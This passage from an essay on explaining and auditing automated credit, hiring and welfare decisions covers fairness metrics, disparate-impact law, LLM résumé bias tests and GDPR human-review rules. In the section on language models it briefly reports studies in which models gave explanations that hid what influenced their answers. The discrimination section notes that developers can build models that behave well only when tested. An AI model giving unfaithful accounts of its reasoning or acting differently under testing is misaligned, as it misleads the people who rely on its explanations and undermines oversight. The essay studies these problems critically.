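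Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence could justify reversing a decision. One is a wrong input. If the man can prove that he never missed a payment, the bank should rerun the scorecard and approve him. Huang and Grote reach a similar view through the case of Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual might happen to mention the ratio and let her notice the error, but showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be much more reliable, and the woman with the missing credit limit needed the same check.

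Another kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. For example, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student can produce dated drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the software's data, but a teacher who has seen the drafts has more evidence.

The third is disagreement among equally accurate models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and these choices can change its decisions about particular people without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally accurate models that differ only in these choices, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever answer the data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so if the bank picks one at random, it has at least a 30% chance of picking one that misjudges her.

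That disagreement is a good reason for the bank to look at her application again, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, all 70 refusals are correct. And if all 100 models learned from the same faulty records, they could all agree and still be wrong.

Huang and Grote would let applicants put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, perhaps with a caseworker to help them choose. This would make it harder for a bank to give only the explanation that suits it. The questions are limited because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Caseworkers also cost money, and well-informed applicants might learn to game the system. The expense seems reasonable for a mortgage or a welfare claim, but for a €10 phone contract, showing people their data and letting them correct it would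 probably achieve most of the benefit.

A poor explanation could be worse than none if it discourages people from appealing. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from ResponseSource, reports research in which explaining how the AI worked made people trust court rulings more and made them less likely to want to appeal unfavourable ones. That avoids needless appeals if the ruling was right. But if such explanations can't show whether a decision was wrong, they may deter people with good cases as well as bad ones.

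### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can write out its reasons in plain English, but that doesn't solve the problem. It generates those reasons as text, just as it generates the decision, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the decision. People have the same weakness, as shown by the participants who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1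 in 39%.

Those models are now old, and tests of this kind have become less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such tests depend on tricking models or catching them in errors, which gets harder as models improve. They instead tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

The researchers gave 18 models short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Five other models, acting as observers, then predicted that model's answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. For example, if the explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a 30%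 gain.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

But explanations misled all five observers in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

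The models' explanations don't seem to have been especially misleading about sex, at least when the models predicted people's incomes. Changing a person's sex, race or age made a misleading explanation no more likely, while changing their education made one about 1.4 times as likely. The explanations seem to have been less accurate about how the models used the most relevant facts than about any prejudice.

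These results are better than the 2025 ones suggested, but they do little to help a lender meet its duty to explain. An explanation that improves predictions on average can still be false for the applicant who receives it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may do better, but the commercial models tested showed no clear trend towards more faithful explanations as size increased.

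Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations do, may not fill the gap either. Freiesleben and colleagues didn't analyse its methods, but they doubt that these methods alone would give people enough evidence to overturn a decision.

If the bank uses a scorecard to make the decision and a language model only to write the letter, staff can check every sentence against the scorecard. But when the language model makes the decision, they have little to check the letter against except more tests of the model.

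### Do applicants need causes or reasons?

Explanation software may be designed to solve the wrong problem. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper with a duty to explain while customers learn nothing they can use.

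Górski uses credit as an example. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has entitled borrowers to a clear explanation of a credit check even if automated processing was only "involved" in it. A list of weights would not help them. Górski describes studies in which even lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of standard explanation software, which highlighted passages of text instead of giving the facts and arguments they were used to.

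In Górski's view, people need a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the rules that apply, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. A judge can't justify a ruling just by citing an expert witness's conclusion, and a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a score.

This is close to Zerilli and colleagues' view that practical reasons are enough, and it is right about what should go in the letter. But a justification can be persuasive and false. The bank in the example could tell the man that his €30,000 income is too little to support the loan. That sounds sensible, and he might well accept it. But the same scorecard would approve someone with the same income and address history who had never missed a payment, so low income alone can't be why he failed. The bank, or an auditor, can discover this only by testing the model. The man doesn't need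 the causal account, but somebody has to have it before anyone can trust the justification.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify the whole system to the public, by standards the public has set politically. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as keeping a cleaner house or moving to a new one. Even if the advice were accurate, the parents would have little choice but to follow it and would be unable to ask whether the demand was reasonable. The correct counterfactual explanation would then increase the state's power over them.

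A public justification would let voters and journalists challenge the demand. The family would still need their own explanation, because they also need to know whether the agency has confused them with somebody else.

### Using models that need less explaining

If explanations of black boxes are so unreliable, an institution could avoid black boxes when the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin famously argued for this in 2019. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, though mostly because their own staff find them easier to work with and improve.

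Where several models perform equally well, as Freiesleben and colleagues expect, a bank can choose one that people can read without losing accuracy. The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate and would therefore harm applicants, does not apply in those cases.

Where a readable model is less accurate, the bank should weigh the lost accuracy against the mistakes that better explanations help people correct. Suppose a black-box model wrongly refuses 9,000 of 100,000 sound applicants and a readable model wrongly refuses 10,000. If nobody manages to overturn a black-box refusal, the readable model leaves fewer sound applicants refused once more than one in ten of its mistakes are reversed. The bank has to count successful challenges to know which model is better for its customers.

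Readable models can still be unfair, and they can still run on bad data. Robodebt's rule was a single division. But a bank with a readable model can write a letter like this one to the man who scored 5:

> You scored 5 points and needed 8. Our records show an income of €30,000, one missed payment and two years at your address. The missed payment lowered your score by 3 points, and without it we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you had earned €45,000 or had lived at your address for five years. A higher income or more time at your address never lowers the score. If any of these records is wrong, you can send us evidence and we will recalculate your score.

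A bank with a black-box model could write most of that letter by running the model a few more times. It would struggle to promise that a higher income never lowers the score unless it had built the model to guarantee that.

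## Is the duty to be fair stricter, or only easier to test?

The man who scored 5 can check his letter against his own records, but he can't tell from it whether the bank refuses people like him more often than others. Discrimination mostly shows up in comparisons between people. Software makes many more of these comparisons possible and may increase what the bank has to do about the results.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

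Most of the legal argument about biased models has taken place in the United States, where the law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, even without hostility. As Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, an employer can't rate women lower for leaving their jobs sooner, even if sound statistics show that they do. An employer also can't adopt a neutral-looking test in order to keep a group out.

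Disparate impact doesn't depend on motive. If a police force requires recruits to run at a certain speed and far fewer women than men can do it, the force must show that the job requires that speed. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two defences of this rule. One is that it catches bad motives that nobody can prove. The other is that neutral rules shouldn't keep disadvantaged groups at the bottom, whatever anyone intended. A model has no motives, so someone who accepts only the first defence has less reason to apply the rule to it. Under the second defence, the harm to the people refused is the same whether a model or a manager caused it.

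A scorecard that deducted points for being a woman would be an obvious case of disparate treatment, and banks leave such variables out. The harder problem is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Suppose 80% of the people in one postcode are Black, compared with 10% elsewhere. A model that marks down that postcode will mostly mark down Black applicants without using their race. If a manager chose the postcode in order to mark down Black applicants, the bank has committed disparate treatment. If the training software gave it weight because it helped to predict defaults, nobody intended to discriminate, and generally only the rule on disparate impact applies. Deleting the postcode may not help much, because a model with hundreds of inputs can often reconstruct it from the others.

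In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in a case involving a proxy of this kind. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate may well help to predict whether its graduates repay, but using it means judging each applicant partly by whether other people from the same college repaid their loans.

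### Questions nobody can put to a manager

People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, or not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model makes the decision, even if nobody can understand the model by reading its code. Investigators can examine how the developers built it and then run it to see what it does.

"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from past data. Investigators can ask which outcome the trainer had to predict, which data it used, and how the screener's score would change if an applicant's details were different. They can then trace a gap between groups to its sources.

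Suppose a firm's model recommends 30% of men and 20% of women for a sales job. Investigators retrain it to predict sales per hour instead of total sales, which counted against people who worked part time, and the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6. They then remove a variable for unbroken employment, and the gap falls to 3. The rest may come from differences that existed before anyone applied, such as unequal access to training. If a human manager had produced the same 10-point gap, the investigators would have only the manager's own account of what caused it.

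Changing one detail at a time is the simplest of these tests and the easiest to misuse. If a model doesn't take race as an input, changing an applicant's race can't change the score, so a bank could pass this test even if its scorecard relied heavily on proxies for race. Examining what the model was trained to predict, and on what data, often reveals more.

Kleinberg and colleagues say the argument depends on firms storing the training data and the other components of the model, recording the objective they chose, and making all of it available for examination. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The conditions are hard to meet. The Houston teachers' expert couldn't get enough information from the software company to reproduce the teachers' scores, and researchers have shown that developers can build models that behave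 well only when someone is testing them. A bank that retrains its model every month and deletes the old version may no longer have the model that refused an applicant in March.

Under this argument, discrimination becomes easier to prove, but what counts as discrimination doesn't change. It also calls for a new duty to keep evidence. A bank can store a model and its data for a later lawsuit, but it could hardly have kept a full record of its loan officers' thinking.

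Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that removing race from a model can make it less fair. If teachers write weaker references for Black students than for equally able white students, a model that includes race can adjust for the difference, while a model without it treats the references as equally accurate for both groups. Discrimination law often forbids this use of race, so the ban on disparate treatment can preserve a disparate impact that the model could have corrected.

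Better predictions can help disadvantaged groups too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York courts suggesting that an algorithm ranking defendants by risk could have let judges jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, would have benefited most. But this is an estimate of what was possible, and judges might not follow the ranking.

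### Three ways to measure fairness

Even an investigator with complete access has to decide what to compare. For a lending model that refuses people it expects to default, the usual measures are:

- The selection-rate ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's. American employment guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact.
- Equal error rates mean that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of sound applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of future defaulters whom it approves.
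- Equal predictive value means that a refusal is equally likely to be right in both groups. The predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would really have defaulted.

Each of these sounds like something a fair bank should achieve, but it usually can't achieve all of them. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would default. The model catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so correct refusals make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong refusals by the share of the group who would have repaid, 1 − p, gives

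false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never wrongly refuses anyone or catches no defaulters. The table shows the false positive rates when both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

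| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly refused | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 40 |
| Approved | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

A sound applicant from group A is four times as likely to be refused as one from group B. The bank could equalise the false positive rates by refusing another 120 sound applicants from group B, but this would help nobody and would lower the predictive value for group B to 50%. Or it could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the predictive value at 80%, but then it would catch only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters.

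The selection-rate ratio here is 500/800, or 0.625, well below four-fifths. Even a model that made no mistakes would approve 500 people from group A and 800 from group B, so the ratio would be the same.

A dispute over COMPAS, the tool used in Eric Loomis's case, involved this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who didn't reoffend to have been rated higher risk. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups.

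The formula applies whoever or whatever makes the decision. If loan officers had refused the same 700 people, their false positive rates would also have been 20% and 5%. But nobody asks fifty officers to agree on a false positive rate. A bank that uses a model has to set a cut-off, and it can calculate how each option would affect each group. Kleinberg and colleagues welcome this because people can then use numbers to argue about the trade-off. However, people outside the bank may not see the choice unless a law makes the bank disclose it.

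Wrongful refusals seem most important to equalise when they deprive an applicant of a home or a job, but the bank can only estimate them, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. The selection-rate ratio is cruder, but anyone with the decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate it, so it is a sensible place to start an investigation. The base rates also need investigating. If group A defaults more often partly because lenders have charged its members higher interest, a model that predicts those defaults accurately will continue that unfairness.

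### Another model, just as accurate

If a firm's method produces a gap between groups, the firm can still defend itself in a disparate-impact case by showing a good business reason for the method. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that the person suing can then respond with a less discriminatory alternative, which is another method that would serve the firm equally well and have less disparate impact.

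Less discriminatory alternatives are much easier to find for models, because equally accurate models can produce different results for the same person. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that some of these models will almost always be less discriminatory than the one a firm picked. A firm can't sensibly call its model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort. The paper therefore proposes a legal duty to make a reasonable search.

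Suppose a bank's current model predicts repayment correctly for 85% of applicants, and approves 560 of 1,000 Black applicants and 800 of 1,000 white applicants, so the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.70. The bank trains 200 other models, varying the inputs and the random starting numbers, and finds one that is also correct for 85% of applicants but approves 640 Black applicants and 780 white applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.82. The bank may have other reasons to keep the first model, but it can't justify that choice by accuracy.

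The search can only shrink gaps that come from the choice of model, and it doesn't resolve the conflict between fairness measures. "Equally accurate" also has to allow for small differences. If the alternative were right 84.9% of the time, the bank would make one more mistake per 1,000 applicants while approving 80 more Black applicants per 1,000, and most people would probably call that equal enough. The bank should also confirm the result on fresh data, because the model that looks fairest out of 200 may look that way partly by luck.

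A more basic objection is that a bank takes race into account when it compares models by their effect on racial groups. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a version of this argument in a suit against New Jersey, contending that the state's disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

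*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the objection some support. The Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. But those firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas a bank that compares models before using any of them takes nothing away from anyone. Whichever model it picks will apply the same rule to every applicant without using race. An employer who drops a pointless strength test because few women pass it does much the same. Setting a different cut-off for each race would be different because it would use race to judge individual applicants.

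Here automation makes the duty stricter in practice as well as easier to test. A bank could never have tried 200 alternative teams of loan officers on the same files, so nobody could have blamed it for not finding a fairer team. It can try 200 alternative models at modest cost. If the legal test is whether a fairer method was reasonably available, a bank that uses models must do more to meet the same test.

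### Identical résumés, different names

The usual fairness test for a language model, which reads a whole application as text, predates the technology. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names to measure the effect of race. It applies the same method to gender, giving a model identical résumés under men's and women's names and asking, among other things, how qualified each candidate is.

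*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied this approach to 14 models, giving each more than 24,000 paired postings. It followed the method that Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had used on human employers in 2022. The results for OpenAI's models changed direction over time:

| OpenAI model from | Gap by race, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white applicants |
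| 2024 | 0.61 in favour of Black applicants |
| 2026 | No gap found |

The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats a preference in either direction as a failure, which seems right, since an earlier model's opposite bias does not help an applicant who is rejected now.

Kline, Rose and Walters found that large American employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. The 2023 model's gap was almost the same size, although a model's choice in a simulation isn't quite the same as a call from an employer. Kline and colleagues needed about 83,000 fictitious applications to measure the human gap. An employer can repeat the test on its own model whenever the vendor updates it, and the changes from one year to the next suggest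 that employers should.

Models can be biased in particular jobs even when the average gap is zero. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements across six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The models recommended women less strongly when an advertisement used assertive, "agentic" language, and warmer, more cooperative language partly reversed this. The effect of assertive language was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means an effect in every comparison. Wording that hinted at excluding people had a much larger effect on the scores of non-white candidates, between 0.65 and 0.76.

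Those numbers probably overstate the effect on a real applicant, because most of it in the paper came from an explicit label giving the candidate's race or sex, which few résumés contain. But the results suggest that employers should test a model with their own job advertisements, because a model that shows no bias with someone else's may still show it with theirs.

Paired tests also miss most disparate impact. They change only the name on a résumé, so they detect a model that treats Emily and Lakisha differently. A model that marks down every career break will treat both résumés the same but still reject more women, because women take more of them.

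### The federal retreat

The US government stopped asking for some of these tests just as they were becoming easier to run. Executive Order 14281, which the NCLC dates to 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

The consumer finance bureau followed in November 2025 with a proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, the credit regulation that also governs refusal letters. About 64,500 people and organisations commented, and most opposed it. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed and published it in April 2026 as *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but it now states that the act doesn't recognise one. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate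 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which adds that courts may not agree with the bureau.

The CFPB's main argument is that the credit act lacks the wording about results that the Supreme Court relied on in a 2015 housing case. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims in that case largely because the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB also worries that the effects test leads lenders to think about race when they design their policies and discourages them from trying new ones.

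Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Two federal appeals courts have read the act that way, though the CFPB objects that they barely analysed its text. The 2015 ruling is a bigger difficulty for the bureau, because it also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the housing act, which, like the credit act, has no phrase about results. The bureau answers that that section's exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if Congress expected such claims, and that the credit act contains nothing similar. That is a respectable reading, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows these claims.

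Supporters of the change told the bureau that borrowers are still protected, because a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race commits disparate treatment. That protection doesn't cover proxies that software finds during training without anyone intending it, the kind a model is most likely to contain. The new rule may also discourage testing. A lender liable only for intentional discrimination might worry that if it finds a gap and keeps using the model, someone will use the test as evidence of intent.

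Other agencies have taken the same position. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. People refused a mortgage or a job can still bring these claims without an agency's help.

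On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the credit rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### States and private lawsuits

Many lenders will probably have to keep testing anyway because of state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).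 A state also pursued Earnest. Colorado, however, has replaced its law on AI discrimination with one that is mainly about disclosure.

The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). If he is right, one vendor's tool produced the kind of shared error that can shut someone out everywhere.

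Workday argued that it wasn't liable because it isn't the employer. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

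Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* quotes the judge calling this position "odd", since it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state instead.

These rulings matter partly because they can give applicants access to evidence, though none of them decides whether the software discriminates. An employer that rents a screening tool may have neither the training data nor the objective, so an applicant who could sue only the employer might never get the material that Kleinberg and colleagues' argument requires. An applicant who can sue the vendor could obtain it.

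### Testing needs data about race

A bank can compare groups only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses. Some commenters on the new rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using these estimates to check their own compliance.

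EU law bans indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, in employment and some other fields. But the GDPR treats ethnic origin, religion and health as sensitive data, which institutions can't normally use without explicit consent or another specific exception. A bank that obeys both laws can therefore struggle to find out whether its model is fair.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception covers a bank that builds its own high-risk scoring system but not one that only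 deploys a system it bought, although the deployer, not the provider, sees the real applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to other AI systems.

The restrictions have a good reason, as the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality showed. A bank that collects data on ethnicity for testing has to keep it away from the model and the staff who make the decisions, and convince applicants that it will. Sex and age aren't sensitive data under the GDPR, so the Vienna bank can already compare its refusals of men and women, or of younger and older applicants, without relying on the exception.

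## When must a human be involved, and what counts?

The Vienna bank could compare its refusals of men and women every month without any employee reading an application. But EU law generally forbids banks to leave the refusals to software. The ban has exceptions, and it doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in each decision. Whether a bank may use software this way therefore depends largely on how much that person has to do.

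### From French judges to Article 22

The rule began with the French law of 1978, which applied only to courts. In 1995 an EU directive turned the idea into a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the current version. As Rijo explains, it applies only if all of these are true:

- There is a decision about a person.
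- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit, or it affects the person in a "similarly significant" way.

The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The woman's refusal is therefore covered if no employee considered it, though most online advertising is not covered.

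A decision that meets all these conditions is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Software can use sensitive data for these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

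In guidelines they adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a ban, even though its text describes a "right". On their reading, a bank can't automate its refusals just because nobody has objected. The ban protects people who don't know that software refused them and so wouldn't think to object.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice had to settle what counts as a "decision" in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

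In December 2023, the EU court ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So having a loan officer at the end of the process may not be enough to avoid Article 22. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the bureau that produced it has in effect made the decision.

The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants below a certain score clearly relies strongly on it, but a bank that refuses 60% of them is harder to classify. Under the ruling, the same score can be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does, so a credit bureau has to find out how its customers use its scores to know its own duties.

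### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and on 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

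Uber's software suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The Dutch authority found that the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They affected drivers significantly, because a blocked driver can't earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

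Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine among those drivers gives a misleading figure of about €6.5 million each, because it leaves out the other years and everyone Uber suspended temporarily, and because the authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover.

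In Sterling's report, Uber defends the temporary suspensions mainly by saying they were short, and does not say that a person approved each one. The appeal may therefore depend partly on whether losing a few days' income is "similarly significant", as it surely is for a driver with rent due that week. The dispute about permanent deactivations is more about the facts, since Uber and the authority disagree over whether a person was involved at all.

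### The cheapest reviewer

If an Uber employee had clicked "confirm" on every suspension, the company could have argued that Article 22 didn't apply. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, writes that a company making this argument can avoid the article's ban and safeguards, and may also decide that it needn't tell people about the software. People who don't know about the software can hardly complain that its reviewer did nothing, so the breach becomes almost impossible to detect.

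Suppose, with made-up figures, that a bank refuses 10,000 people a month and has three ways to involve its staff.

| Arrangement | Staff time a month | People whose case gets a real review |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk clicks through every refusal, at 10 seconds each | 28 hours | None |
| An officer reviews refusals on request, at 15 minutes each, and 300 people ask | 75 hours | 300 |
| An officer reviews every refusal before it goes out, at 15 minutes each | 2,500 hours | 10,000 |

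If the clerk's clicks counted as human involvement, the cheapest arrangement would also free the bank from the most duties. Applicants would be worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because they would lose the right to ask for a review and get nothing in return. Regulators therefore ask whether the involvement is meaningful.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recently checked how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most of the employers said their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and picked who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the lowest.

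The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers but spends the time on the greens, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person submitted them. If 500 people apply and 300 get a red rating, that hiring round contains at least 300 solely automated decisions alongside some human ones.

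In a survey cited by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff told the background-checking company Zinc that they automated rejections entirely.

### What counts as meaningful

Under the European guidelines of 2017, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers other information as well as the software's output. If a person applies the output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

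UK statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO asks whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. A person has to be involved in the decision about each candidate. Helping to design the model or choose its weights doesn't count, because that happens before the software assesses any candidate.

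In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went a little further, saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

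An officer who sees only "604, refuse" would fail all these tests even if she were free to overrule it, because she would have no information that could give her a reason to. If the bank gives her the woman's credit file and 15 minutes, she probably passes the European and ICO tests. She might still fail the committee's, because having seen the 604 first could influence how she reads the file. The bank could address that by asking her to judge the file before showing her the score. Whether reviewers do better that way has to be tested by experiment, because a legal definition can't settle it.

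None of the tests specifies how often a reviewer should disagree with the software. An officer who upholds 98% of refusals may be checking a good model carefully or upholding them without checking. American bank examiners want overrides to be rare, so a bank that complies will look like one that rubber-stamps decisions if judged only by its override rate. To tell the difference, a regulator needs to know what the officer read, how long she spent and what she wrote down.

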